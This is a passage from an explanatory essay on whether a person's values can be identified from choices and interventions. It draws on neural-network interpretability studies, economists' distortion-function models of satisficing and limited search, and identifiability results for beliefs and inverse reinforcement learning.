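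Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors were necessary for only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations such as addition and are not specific to any game, but a researcher who knew only the results of the removals might mistakenly conclude that the processor contained a "Donkey Kong transistor".

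We should be similarly careful with Nora. If she never chose fruit after losing a certain group of neurons, those neurons might represent her liking for fruit, or they might help her compare options, recognise colours or resist an impulse.

These experiments were crude, though. Jonas and Kording removed only one transistor at a time and recorded only whether each game started. They thought the results would have been more meaningful if they could have made the processor repeat a single mathematical operation. Their study therefore doesn't show that better interventions would fail. It would also be harder to tell whether an intervention had succeeded with Nora's brain, because nobody has a design for it like the one engineers can use to check an explanation of the processor.

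### Several explanations of the same network

A more demanding method starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm. Researchers have developed it for artificial neural networks, which are programs made of simple connected units called neurons. Training adjusts the connections between them. In an *interchange intervention*, researchers run the network on one input and record the activity of some of its neurons. They then run it on a second input, replace those neurons' activity with the recorded values, and see whether the output changes as the hypothesized algorithm predicts. An algorithm passes perfectly if its predictions are right for every combination of inputs.

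Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether only one explanation passes the test. They trained a tiny network, with two inner layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute XOR in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second". For each of two algorithms, they searched for every way of matching its steps to groups of neurons. In total, 159 matches passed the test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

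They also searched for smaller circuits within the network that could compute XOR on their own. They found 85, and on average they could interpret each one as a series of logical operations in about 536 ways. This makes over 45,000 explanations, not counting those that differed only by swapping the meanings of 0 and 1. But the test was weaker here, because each circuit had to give the right outputs and the interpretations of its neurons had to be consistent with one another, but the explanations didn't have to predict the results of interchange interventions.

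Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the inner layers from two neurons to five, the median number of matches that passed the interchange test rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but the improvement levelled off after about four functions. Nora's brain does far more than compute XOR, which might rule out many explanations, but it also has far more parts, which could allow new ones.

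Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved more generally that any algorithm for a task can pass the interchange test on any network that performs the task, if we allow any *alignment map*. The test requires such a map, which is a reversible function that translates the activity of the neurons into the variables of the algorithm. The proof also makes assumptions that are plausible for large networks, such as that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the steps of the algorithm.

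This is possible because the map can be complicated enough to perform the computation that we attribute to the network. The no-free-lunch theorem uses a similar construction, in which the planner contains the whole policy and the reward function has no effect.

The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues gave language models sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the models had to name the recipient. They tested an algorithm that keeps track of the order of the names. With a flexible enough map, the algorithm passed 100% of the tests even on untrained models with random connections, which couldn't do the task.

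Researchers who allow every map can find any algorithm they like in a network. Two restrictions made this harder. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, which can rotate the network's pattern of activity but can't bend it, the algorithm passed almost perfectly only on a fully trained model. When they tested a flexible map on names it hadn't been trained on, it usually failed. But networks seem to store some information in ways that a linear map can't capture, so researchers who allow only linear maps may miss the real algorithm.

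### Replies and further restrictions

Linear maps can mislead too, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found in a study of how the language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. One hypothesis is that the model has an internal variable for whether to carry a one. Using a linear map slightly more flexible than a rotation, the researchers found a pattern of activity that seemed to be this variable. In a successful intervention, copying its value from a sum with no carrying, such as 18 + 11, into the model's calculation of 27 + 64 changed the answer from 91 to 81.

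But removing this pattern reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random patterns of the same size left it at about 99.1% on average. The map had combined two unrelated kinds of activity, one that differed between sums with and without carrying and one that could push the answer up or down by ten. Sutter and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*. In another model, they found a feature that appeared to make a verb singular or plural depending on whether the subject was a man or a woman, which is not a rule of English.

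We could make the same mistake with Nora. Suppose one pattern in her brain tracks whether she has slept well, and another can make her more likely to choose fruit. By combining them, we might conclude that sleeping well makes her want fruit, even if her brain never connects the two.

Sutter and colleagues also show how to catch some of these mistakes. We can remove the supposed variable and see whether the network still works, though networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. We can also check whether the pattern that carries the information is the same one that changes the output. The two patterns lined up for ordinary subject-verb agreement but were at right angles for the parasite features.

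*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), an earlier defence of the method, accepts that we need to restrict which maps we allow. It proposes approaching this by considering how well an explanation generalises and predicts. This would count against a map that works only for familiar names.

Geiger and colleagues also show that we can divide up even a simple circuit in different ways. Their circuit takes four inputs, checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, and outputs 1 if both checks give the same result. We would naturally describe it with one variable for each check. But we could replace the second variable with one that holds the final answer, which the output then copies. We can translate either description exactly into the other, but a simple intervention in one can be complicated in the other. Fixing the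 second check at "match" in the first description means making the final answer copy the first check in the second description. To choose between the descriptions, we have to decide which interventions count as basic.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm respond identically to corresponding interventions, we can't tell from this where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. Requiring each variable to have its own separate group of neurons rules out descriptions that mix everything together, but it assumes that the network is organised this way.

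Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not always need a single explanation. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and they can use whichever is more convenient. Similarly, an engineer who wants to predict or control a network could use any explanation that works. But an assistant can't treat two explanations of Nora as interchangeable if her desire for cake is a value in one and a mistake in the other.

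With enough restrictions, we might settle on a single algorithm for Nora's brain, or at least a small family of similar ones. We could require a simple map, test it on new situations, check that each part is necessary and decide in advance which interventions count as basic. Any proposal that matches an algorithm to a brain, such as MetaEthical.AI, needs rules like these. But these rules are about how the brain works, so they would give us at most an accurate white box whose parts we would still have to label.

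Armstrong suggests adding rules based on what we already believe about preferences until only something that is clearly a preference fits. For example, preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, and sudden changes in them often accompany a personal crisis. Each rule excludes some absurd labellings, but it can also exclude the right one or let in a wrong one. If Nora has grabbed cake in a hurry since she was at school, the habit may have changed less than her tastes, so a rule based on slow change could label the habit as a preference. Armstrong hopes that a few rules will be enough, but accepts that people's beliefs, preferences and biases may be too entangled to separate even with many examples.

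## How much varied conditions reveal once the decision process is known

Suppose we had finished labelling the parts of Nora's brain and knew exactly how her values turn into choices. We would have one planner to consider instead of every possible planner, so the no-free-lunch theorem would no longer apply. Economists have worked out how much a person's choices under different conditions would then reveal, and the answer depends heavily on the planner. With some planners, two or three conditions are enough to show how to help her, but with others, even a complete record of her choices in every condition would not determine her values.

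### The distortion function

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, assume that a person has one true ranking of the options, and that details irrelevant to their interests distort it. Economists call such a detail a *frame*. The order of desserts on a canteen's menu is a frame if it affects what Nora takes but not how good each dessert is for her. A *distortion function* describes how her true ranking and the frame together produce her choices.

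Benkert and Netzer (2015), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, use a version in which each combination of a ranking and a frame leads to exactly one pattern of choices. If Nora's true ranking is *P* and the frame is *f*, she chooses as though her ranking were *d*(*P*, *f*). We can find this apparent ranking by holding the frame fixed and watching what she takes as different desserts sell out. In our earlier terms, *P* is a reward function that records only the order of her options, *f* is a condition and *d* is a planner. The invariance assumption is built in, because *P* stays the same whatever the frame.

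A ranking *P* is *identifiable* if, for every rival ranking *Q*, *d*(*P*, *f*) differs from *d*(*Q*, *f*) in at least one frame *f*.

Benkert and Netzer developed this to study *nudges*, which are changes to how options are presented that aim to improve people's choices without restricting them. One example is moving the salad to the front of a cafeteria. To know whether a nudge improves someone's choices, we need to know something about their true preferences, and their choices under other frames may be the only evidence.

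### Two ways of missing the best dessert

Suppose the canteen sells apples (*a*), brownies (*b*), cake (*c*) and doughnuts (*d*), and Nora's true ranking is *c*, *a*, *b*, *d*. We know her planner but not her ranking, so we start with 24 possible rankings.

In Benkert and Netzer's model of *limited search*, Nora orders from a screen that shows two desserts on the first page and two on the second. If any dessert on the first page is in stock, she takes the best one available there and never looks at the second page. Otherwise, she takes the best dessert on the second page. The frame is the pair of desserts on the first page.

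With *a* and *b* on the first page, Nora takes an apple whenever there is one, although she would prefer cake. Her apparent ranking is *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*. But we know that she compares desserts properly only when they are on the same page, so we trust only that she prefers *a* to *b* and *c* to *d*. Six of the 24 possible rankings agree with both preferences. We then change which desserts are on the first page and repeat this.

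| First page | Apparent ranking | What we learn | Rankings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | *a* beats *b*, *c* beats *d* | 6 |
| *a*, *d* | *a*, *d*, *c*, *b* | *a* beats *d*, *c* beats *b* | 4 |
| *a*, *c* | *c*, *a*, *b*, *d* | *c* beats *a*, *b* beats *d* | 1 |

The four rankings left after the second frame all have *a* and *c* as the best two desserts, so we already know the best layout for the screen. If we put *a* and *c* on the first page, Nora will compare them and take the one she prefers. An assistant that had to order for her without asking would also need the third observation, because either dessert could still be her favourite.

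The other model is *satisficing*, which the economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1955. Nora now goes through the desserts in the order the canteen lists them and takes the first one that is good enough. If none is, she goes back and takes the best. Suppose we know that exactly two desserts, her top two, are good enough for her. The frame is the order of the list.

When the list is alphabetical, Nora takes an apple whenever there is one, because she reaches it before the cake. If there are no apples she takes cake, and if there is neither she takes a brownie over a doughnut. Her apparent ranking is *a*, *c*, *b*, *d*. Her true ranking must be either *c*, *a*, *b*, *d* or *a*, *c*, *b*, *d*, so we learned more from this one frame than from two frames of limited search.

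But we can't learn any more. If we list the cake before the apples, Nora takes the cake whichever of the two she prefers. Her preference between them makes no difference to her choice in any of the 24 possible orders, so observing her under all of them would not tell us whether she prefers apples or cake, which is the one thing we need to know to decide which to list first.

A limited searcher and a satisficer behave much alike. In both cases, Nora misses the cake because she stops looking too soon. But a limited searcher compares the desserts on a page, so we can get her to compare any pair by rearranging the pages. A satisficer never compares two desserts that are both good enough.

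### When no amount of data rules out any frame

These examples illustrate a general result. Benkert and Netzer prove that enough data will reveal the best frame for a person if and only if that person's true ranking is identifiable. They assume that each ranking has some frame that doesn't distort it, though this frame may differ between rankings.

Identifiability is necessary because if two rankings lead to the same choices in every frame, no frame can be best for both. A frame that was best for both would have to leave both undistorted, and people with the two rankings would then choose differently in it.

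Even when we can't find the best frame, we might hope to rule out some bad ones. Sometimes we can. Suppose the data can't tell us whether Nora prefers *a* to *b*, and one frame risks a mistake between those two while another risks the same mistake and also makes her confuse *c* with *d*. We can safely discard the second frame. For satisficing, though, even this is impossible, because it has what Benkert and Netzer call the *frame-cancellation property*:

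*d*(*d*(*P*, *f*₁), *f*₂) = *d*(*P*, *f*₂) for every ranking *P* and every pair of frames *f*₁ and *f*₂.

Suppose Omar has the same planner as Nora, and his true ranking is the one she appears to have under the first frame. The left-hand side describes his choices in the second frame. The equation implies that these are exactly the choices Nora makes there, so the first frame has no effect on them.

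For example, Nora's true ranking is *c*, *a*, *b*, *d*, but her apparent ranking under an alphabetical list is *a*, *c*, *b*, *d*, which is Omar's true ranking. Under a reversed list, they both reach the cake before the apples and take it. They also choose alike under every other list, so nobody could tell them apart by their choices.

Any ranking Nora displays in a frame might therefore be her true one. If it is, that frame is ideal for her, and any frame that changes her choices makes them worse. This argument works for every frame, so we can't rule out any of these rankings, however much data we collect. This isn't true of limited search. If Omar's true ranking were *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, which is how Nora appears to rank the desserts in the first row of the table, he would reveal this in the second frame by preferring brownies to cake.

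Satisficing is one of several planners with this property. Another is to always take whichever of two options is the default, as many employees may do when their employer enrols them in a pension plan. The frame then determines the choice, whatever the person prefers. Benkert and Netzer also describe a broader family of planners in which a person can tell good options from bad ones but can't distinguish between options within each group, so the frame determines which of those they choose.

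### How many observations it takes

When rankings are identifiable, the number of frames we need varies greatly. For limited search with at least three options, Benkert and Netzer prove that two frames are enough to find the best first page, unless the first page holds exactly half of the options and that half is an odd number, in which case three are enough. This holds whether the menu has four desserts or four hundred, although with the longer menu we would have to watch many more choices to work out the apparent ranking in each frame.

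Other planners can require many more frames. With *m* options there are *m*! possible rankings, and Benkert and Netzer prove that we never need more than *m*! − 1 well-chosen frames to find the best one. But they also construct a planner for which we might need all of them, because each frame in effect tests for one particular ranking, and a negative result rules out only that ranking. In the worst case, we would need 23 frames for four desserts and 3,628,799 for ten, so even when a value is identifiable in principle, the experiment may be too long for anyone to finish.

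### Raising a satisficer's standards

The satisficer's preference stays hidden only while we are limited to rearranging the list. Rubinstein and Salant study a satisficer whose standards vary from day to day. He chooses from *a*, *b* and *c*, which he always considers in alphabetical order. On Mondays he takes *c* whenever it is available and otherwise *a*. On Fridays he takes *a* whenever it is available and otherwise *c*.

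His choices on Monday reveal that he ranks *c* first, *a* second and *b* third. He reached *a* and *b* first but passed over both and took *c*, so only *c* was good enough for him that day, and he must prefer it to the other two. When *c* wasn't available, nothing was good enough, so he went back, compared *a* with *b* properly, and took *a*. On Fridays his standards are lower and he settles for *a*, so the Friday choice is the mistake.

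Benkert and Netzer assume that at least two options are always good enough, so their satisficer never has a Monday like this. With access to Nora's brain, we might be able to give her one by finding the neurons that determine how good a dessert has to be before she stops looking, and raising that standard until only her favourite met it. With an alphabetical list, she would then pass over the apples and take the cake, while someone with the rival ranking *a*, *c*, *b*, *d* would still take an apple. Because the two rankings would now lead to different choices, Nora's would be identifiable, even though her tastes and the rest of her planner had not changed.

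This is the clearest way a causal model could help identify someone's values. In the earlier examples with an unknown planner, each new condition added new ways for Nora to make mistakes, and we learned nothing about her values. Here, we know how the new condition affects her choices, so a single intervention can settle a question that no amount of rearranging the list could.

Just measuring her standard would also help. Benkert and Netzer consider the case where part of the frame is hidden, as it would be if Nora's standard rose and fell without our noticing. Her behavior so far might then fit two rankings, one of which would eventually lead her to do something we haven't seen. Until she does, we can't tell whether she has the other ranking or the right moment hasn't come. If we could read her standard from her brain and set it ourselves, we wouldn't have to wait to find out.

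We would still need to know that the intervention had raised her standard without changing her tastes. We would also have to believe that she chooses correctly when she is demanding and makes mistakes when she is easily pleased, a belief that is part of the distortion function.

### What the distortion function already assumes

A distortion function specifies, for every possible true ranking, which choices are mistakes. Once we have it, we no longer need to ask whether hurry or the order of a list causes Nora to choose wrongly. We only have to discover her ranking, which we do by correcting for the errors we have assumed.

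Rubinstein and Salant show that these assumptions can lead us to infer the opposite of a preference that a person expresses consistently. In their example, someone ranks four options on two occasions, first as *c*, *b*, *a*, *d* and then as *d*, *b*, *a*, *c*. If we assume that a person who mistakenly reverses two options also reverses everything that truly lies between them, only two true rankings can explain both answers: *c*, *a*, *b*, *d* and *d*, *a*, *b*, *c*. Both place *a* above *b*, even though the person ranked *b* above *a* each time.

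In a more ordinary example, Rubinstein and Salant assume that displaying a product near the till can make it more tempting but never less. If Nora takes an apple from the back of the canteen when there is cake by the till, we can conclude from that one choice that she prefers apples, because the display could only have made the cake more tempting. But if desserts by the till put her off, she might have taken the apple despite preferring cake.

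We can test some of these assumptions against choices. For instance, the man with the varying standards can't be a satisficer who is unable to go back and has to take the last option if nothing was good enough. On Mondays he passes over *a* and *b* to reach *c*, so under these assumptions he would end up with *b* when only *a* and *b* are available, but he takes *a*.

But choices can't settle the matter completely. Benkert and Netzer consider an observer who doesn't know which of several distortion functions is right. One of their examples, with just two options and two frames, fits Nora's original problem.

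| | Unhurried | Rushed |
|---|---|---|
| Hurry misleads her, she prefers fruit | fruit | cake |
| Hurry misleads her, she prefers cake | cake | fruit |
| Leisure misleads her, she prefers fruit | cake | fruit |
| Leisure misleads her, she prefers cake | fruit | cake |

If we knew whether hurry or leisure misleads her, we could infer what she prefers from one lunch. But if either is possible, the first and last rows match what she does equally well and imply opposite preferences, which is the sign flip again in the economists' terms.

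Some uncertainty about the decision process doesn't prevent identification. Benkert and Netzer show that if a distortion function makes every ranking identifiable, the rankings remain identifiable when we also allow that the person may be perfectly rational. So we don't need to know whether Nora makes mistakes, provided we know what kind of mistakes she would make.

### Evidence about the process

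Benkert and Netzer acknowledge that the distortion function is a conjecture, which has to rest on evidence other than choices. They expect psychology and neuroscience to supply more and more of this evidence. For example, we could track someone's eyes or browsing to check whether they ever looked at the second page.

Testing satisficing requires evidence of this kind because final choices alone can't test the theory, as lecture slides from Columbia University explain. If people always look through the options in the same order, a satisficer's choices are indistinguishable from those of someone who always takes the best option. If the order can change every time, satisficing can explain any choices, since we can suppose that every option was good enough and people took the first one they saw.

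*Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) therefore recorded how people's choices developed. In the main experiment, 76 students made choices from 1,066 menus of 10, 20 or 40 options. Each option was a sum of money, written out in words as a string of additions and subtractions, so working out its value took some effort. The students could change their selection whenever they liked. Only the option selected at a random moment counted, and they learned which moment only afterwards, so it paid them to always keep the best option so far selected.

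Most of the students behaved like satisficers. When they switched, they nearly always switched to an option worth more, as they would if they examined the options one by one. They also tended to stop once they found an option above a certain value. This stopping rule described about 86% of their decisions to stop or continue when the sums were simple and 78% when they were complicated, compared with 50% for someone who stopped at random. Caplin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that the students looked at everything but made arithmetic errors. The errors would have had to be implausibly large to explain the results, and they wouldn't have produced such consistent switching from worse options to better ones.

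This is good evidence that people satisfice, and it shows that process data can distinguish between distortion functions when final choices can't. But the researchers already knew that the students wanted more money. If we recorded Nora's changing selections in the same way and she switched from a brownie to cake, our conclusion that she prefers cake would depend on the assumption that people switch to what they like better. We would also never see her switch between apples and cake, because a satisficer stops at the first of the two she finds.

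The students' standards weren't fixed, either. With simple sums, they stopped at about $9.54 when there were 10 options and at about $15.54 when there were 40, and they settled for less when the sums were harder. Inferring values from satisficing would therefore require knowing how a person's standard depends on the menu.

There is also a question about whether satisficing is a mistake at all. Caplin and colleagues work out the best strategy for someone who finds it tiring to examine options. This person should stop on finding an option worth at least *r*, where *r* solves

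∫ (*z* − *r*) d*F*(*z*) = *κ*/*q*, with the integral running from *r* upwards.

The left-hand side is the expected improvement from examining one more option, if option values *z* follow the distribution *F*. On the right, *κ* is the value lost by searching for one more moment, and *q* is the chance that a moment is long enough to work out what the option is worth. This person should stop when they expect to lose more than they gain by examining another option, so satisficing in this way isn't an error for them.

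The students didn't follow this formula exactly. Their *r* rose with the number of options, but under the formula it shouldn't depend on that number. Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students were using a rule of thumb that works tolerably well in many situations. Still, the formula shows that we can't call Nora's choice of the apple a mistake just because she satisfices. If the effort of looking counts towards her welfare, she may have done well to take the apple and stop looking. Benkert and Netzer's distortion function leaves this effort out and ranks only the desserts. Even if an eye-tracker showed that she never looked at the cake, we couldn't conclude from that alone that she should have.

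### Whether we understand choice well enough

In the University of Zurich's *Nudging Does Not Necessarily Improve Decisions*, Netzer acknowledges that economics, psychology and neuroscience don't yet agree on a model of how people decide, and that until they do, we can't say conclusively whether nudging makes sense.

The economist Douglas Bernheim is more doubtful. In *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics* (2008), he wrote that a complete model of complex economic decisions, built up from the workings of the brain, seemed a remote prospect at the time. In a 2016 survey of welfare economics, he described our understanding of most choice processes as "partial and imperfect". Many different models can explain the same choices, and they are hard to rule out. If a model fails in a new experiment, its supporters can say that something else also affected the result, or adjust the model until it fits.

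A complete causal model of Nora's brain would answer these complaints, because we would know the process. But Bernheim also objects that people can agree completely about a process and still disagree about what is good for the person, and such a model wouldn't answer that so easily. In his example, a rule gives each option two scores. The person discards every option whose first score is below some threshold, then takes the remaining option with the highest second score. Suppose Nora's brain follows this rule with a threshold of 5.

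| Dessert | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | 9 | 4 |
| Apple | 7 | 8 |
| Brownie | 3 | 9 |

She discards the brownie and takes the apple. Three economists predict the same choices from every menu but interpret her two scores differently. One thinks the first score measures how much she likes a dessert and the second how eye-catching it is. On this reading, she is a satisficer and would have been better off with the cake. Another thinks the reverse, so her problem is limited attention, and she would have been better off with the brownie, which she failed to notice. The third thinks both scores measure things she values and struggles to reconcile.

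Bernheim considers settling this by asking people how satisfied they are and seeing which score their answers follow. He expects the answers to often follow both, because attractive things tend to catch the eye. With a causal model, we could do better, for example by shining a lamp on the brownie and seeing which of its scores goes up. That would be convincing if we assumed that the lamp makes the brownie more noticeable but no more likeable. Most people would grant this mild structural assumption, but it is the same kind that Armstrong needed to tell a belief from a preference.

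A more basic worry is that there may be no true ranking for the distortion function to distort. Bernheim suspects that people weigh up the different sides of their experience when they have to choose, with weights that depend on the context, rather than consulting a ranking already in their heads. Hausman, in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, similarly objects that behavioural economists can't measure mistakes against people's purified preferences when the economists' own research has found that people lack a stable ranking. If they are right, working backwards from Nora's choices to *P* would give us a ranking that she doesn't have.

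Bernheim proposes a check on this. An economist might claim that a man who never orders salad really prefers it, and orders other food only out of habit. If the man wouldn't order salad in any setting, Bernheim thinks we should suspect that the economist has made this preference up. Nora's preference for cake over apples would pass the check, because it shows when we raise her standards. But if we can intervene anywhere in the brain, nearly any preference will pass. Some pattern of stimulation would probably make the man order salad, but that would not be evidence of whether he had wanted it all along. The check is useful only if we already have some idea of which interventions remove a distortion and which create one.

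Bernheim thinks that evidence about the decision process can sometimes show that a choice was faulty. Suppose that people choosing from a long list rarely look at the items near the bottom, and can't remember them afterwards even when we pay them for correct answers. We could then conclude that they had false or incomplete information about their options, without knowing what they prefer. To find out what they would have chosen with correct and complete information, we would have to give it to them.

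## Changing what a person knows

Nora might rent an umbrella because she expects rain or because she hates getting wet. To infer her values from that choice, we need to know what she believed when she made it, and we often can't infer her beliefs from her choices. We can separate the effects of her beliefs and values by giving her new information that changes her beliefs, provided that it doesn't also change her values and that we know how she responds to it.

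### Why beliefs and values are hard to separate

Suppose Nora always does what she expects to be best on average. She thinks the chance of rain is 0.3, and getting soaked would be as bad for her as losing £10, so she would pay up to 0.3 × £10 = £3 to rent an umbrella. She would also pay up to £3 if she thought the chance was 0.6 and minded getting soaked half as much, since 0.6 × £5 = £3. She would make the same choice in both cases at any rental price, so we can't tell them apart from her choices.

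Now suppose we convince her that the chance of rain is exactly 0.5. If getting soaked costs her £10, she will pay up to £5 for an umbrella, and if it costs her £5, she will pay up to £2.50. We can find out which by offering her one for £4. We also learn what she believed at the start, because someone who would lose £10 and pays up to £3 for an umbrella must think the chance of rain is 0.3.

Using a bet to measure Nora's belief about rain assumes that a pound is worth as much to her in the rain as in the sun. On that assumption, if she would pay up to 30p for a ticket worth £1 when it rains, she apparently thinks the chance of rain is 0.3. Economists call a person's utility *state-dependent* when the value of a prize depends on what else happens.

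*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) illustrates the problem with a case that Robert Aumann sketched in a letter to Leonard Savage, who built the standard theory for inferring beliefs from choices. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Suppose he thinks the two outcomes equally likely, but would enjoy money only half as much without her. A dollar if she lives then matters to him twice as much as a dollar if she dies, so he bets as though her chance of survival were two thirds. If he would be too devastated by her death to care about money at all, he would pay nothing for a bet that she will die, just like someone certain she would live.

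Savage's theory assigns Mr Smith a single set of beliefs by assuming that a prize is worth the same to him whatever happens. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, shows that no choice can test this assumption. Let π(*s*) be the probability that a person gives to a state of the world *s*, such as rain, and let *u*(*x*) be the utility of a prize *x*. Pick any positive number γ(*s*) for each state, and define

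π̂(*s*) = π(*s*)γ(*s*)/*E*(γ) and *û*(*x*, *s*) = *u*(*x*)/γ(*s*),

where *E*(γ) is the average of γ under the original probabilities. When we multiply the new probability by the new utility, γ(*s*) cancels. The expected utility of every option changes by the same factor, so the person makes exactly the same choices. There are infinitely many ways to pick γ, and each gives a different account of what the person believes and values.

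This ambiguity remains even though the theory assumes that the person is perfectly rational, so it is a separate problem from the one about planners.

### Asking about hypothetical chances

*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) proposed using a person's preferences under hypothetical probabilities. We might ask Mr Smith how he would bet if his wife's chance of survival were 50%. Since we have fixed the chance, a preference for bets on her survival would show that money is worth more to him if she lives. We could then infer his real belief from his real bets. This requires his actual preferences to be consistent with his hypothetical ones, which Schmeidler and colleagues assume as an axiom.

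But Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, point out that the researcher's choice of hypothetical probability is arbitrary and that the method does not guarantee a unique answer. Mr Smith's bets might imply one set of values at a hypothetical 50% and another at a hypothetical 80%.

We can at least check for this if we can set a belief at several levels. If getting soaked costs Nora £10 whatever she believes, she should pay up to £5 for an umbrella when she thinks the chance of rain is 0.5, and up to £8 when she thinks it is 0.8. If she will pay at most £6 at 0.8, one of our assumptions is wrong. The news about the weather may have changed how much she minds the rain, or she may not weigh probabilities as we supposed. We can't tell which from her payments, but either way we shouldn't trust the £10 figure.

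In *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences*, Karni and Schmeidler get a unique answer by also using comparisons such as "$100 and the operation has succeeded" against "$0 and the operation has failed". Baccelli explains that these comparisons identify a person's beliefs completely unless, like the devastated Mr Smith, the person cares about nothing in some state. But nobody can choose between a world in which Mr Smith's wife has certainly survived and one in which she has certainly died. Baccelli calls such comparisons impossible choices, and argues that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices.

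With access to Mr Smith's brain, we might give him something like a choice about whether his wife lives by making him believe that a button determines it. But he would then be responsible for the outcome. If he gave up a fortune to save her, he might be showing how much he values her life or how much he would hate to have caused her death.

*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) takes a less drastic approach that avoids comparing states. It adds a second event that the person has no stake in once the first is settled. Suppose Mr Smith doesn't care about the colour of a marker on a sealed hospital file, but knows that it is related to the result of his wife's operation. We let him bet on the colour, and the bet counts only if the operation succeeds. Whenever the bet counts, his wife is alive, so a dollar is worth the same to him whichever colour comes up. We can therefore infer from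 his bets how likely he thinks each colour is if she lives. We then repeat this with bets that count only if she dies.

If he thinks the marker is red in 80% of successful operations and 20% of failed ones, and knows that half of all markers are red, then he must think the operation has a 50% chance of success. Once we know what he believes, we can work out from his original bets how much he values money with and without her. This requires finding an event that gives him evidence about the operation but doesn't matter to him in itself.

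### Learning from how a person updates

We usually can't set someone's belief to an exact number, but we can give them evidence. Suppose Nora sees a forecast that predicts rain on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry days. If we assume she knows these rates and updates by Bayes' rule, we can calculate the most she would pay for an umbrella in each of the two cases we couldn't tell apart.

| | Believes 0.3, would lose £10 | Believes 0.6, would lose £5 |
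|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast | £3.00 | £3.00 |
| After a forecast of rain | £6.32 | £4.29 |
| After a forecast of dry weather | £0.97 | £1.36 |

One forecast is therefore enough. *Bayesian Identification* (Lu, 2019) proves a general result of this kind for people whose utility is state-dependent. If the researcher knows how informative the evidence is, then how often people make each choice after seeing it determines both their beliefs and their utilities. If the researcher doesn't know, two treatments are enough, as long as one is strictly more informative than the other. The researcher doesn't need to see what evidence each person received. Bayes' rule restricts how often people should reach each new belief, given their prior beliefs, so a wrong combination of beliefs and utilities generally predicts the wrong choice frequencies.

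The theorem assumes that people update by Bayes' rule and that the evidence affects their beliefs but not their tastes. UC Irvine's *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016), an announcement of a talk by Lu, states both assumptions. The second is our invariance assumption applied to information. Karni treats it as one of the basic ideas of this kind of decision theory.

In the umbrella example, both assumptions can fail undetected. Suppose Nora believes 0.3 and would lose £10, but distrusts the forecast. She thinks it correctly predicts 80% of rainy days, but also predicts rain on about 46% of dry ones. After a forecast of rain, her belief rises only to 0.43 and she pays up to £4.29. After a forecast of dry weather, it falls to 0.14 and she pays up to £1.36. These figures match the right-hand column, so if we assumed she trusted the forecast, we would conclude that she minds the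 rain half as much as she does.

We could catch this mistake by asking Nora to bet on whether it will rain, if we were sure that money is worth the same to her whatever the weather. Or we could read her belief from her brain, if we already knew which part of it represents the chance of rain.

### Changing what actions lead to

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have found similar results by changing a person's environment so that the same actions have different consequences. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an experimenter who can decide where every action leads. They assume that the agent behaves optimally in each new environment, which requires it to understand how the environment has changed.

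Suppose cake is worth 1 to Nora and a doughnut 0, which only fixes the units, and we want to know where an apple falls between them. We offer her an apple or a machine that gives her cake with probability 0.5 and otherwise a doughnut. If she takes the apple, it is worth at least 0.5, so next we set the machine to 0.75. Each offer halves the remaining range, and after ten offers we know the value to within about 0.001. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter with full control over the environment needs only a small, logarithmic number of environments to learn the rewards as precisely as behaviour ever allows.

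Even then, Nora's choices could also be explained by her valuing every dessert equally, because that would make any choice optimal for her. Assuming perfect rationality rules out a planner that ignores what she wants, but it doesn't rule out this indifference. Amin and Singh deal with this by requiring their method to be right only about agents who care what happens.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume a Boltzmann-rational agent, which sometimes chooses worse actions. They prove that if we know its policy π in one environment, the reward *f* for taking action *a* in state *s* must have the form

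*f*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ Σ *T*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′).

Here λ is how randomly the agent acts, γ is how much it cares about the next step compared with this one, and *T* is the chance that the action leads to each possible next state *s*′. The function *v* is the total value of being in each state, and it can be anything, like the arbitrary bonuses that Rawat and Rust describe. With four states and three actions, for example, the reward function has 12 numbers. The policy supplies only eight, because the three probabilities in each state have to add up to 1, and the other four are the values of *v*.

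A second environment changes *T* but not the rewards, so a false *v* that fits the first environment will usually fail in the second. That is why two sufficiently different environments are enough. Observing the agent at two discount factors γ also works.

The formula also shows that adding more environments can't rule out the sign flip. If we replace λ with −λ and *v* with −*v*, we get −*f*, and the policy stays the same in every environment. Cao and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that we know λ and that it isn't negative.

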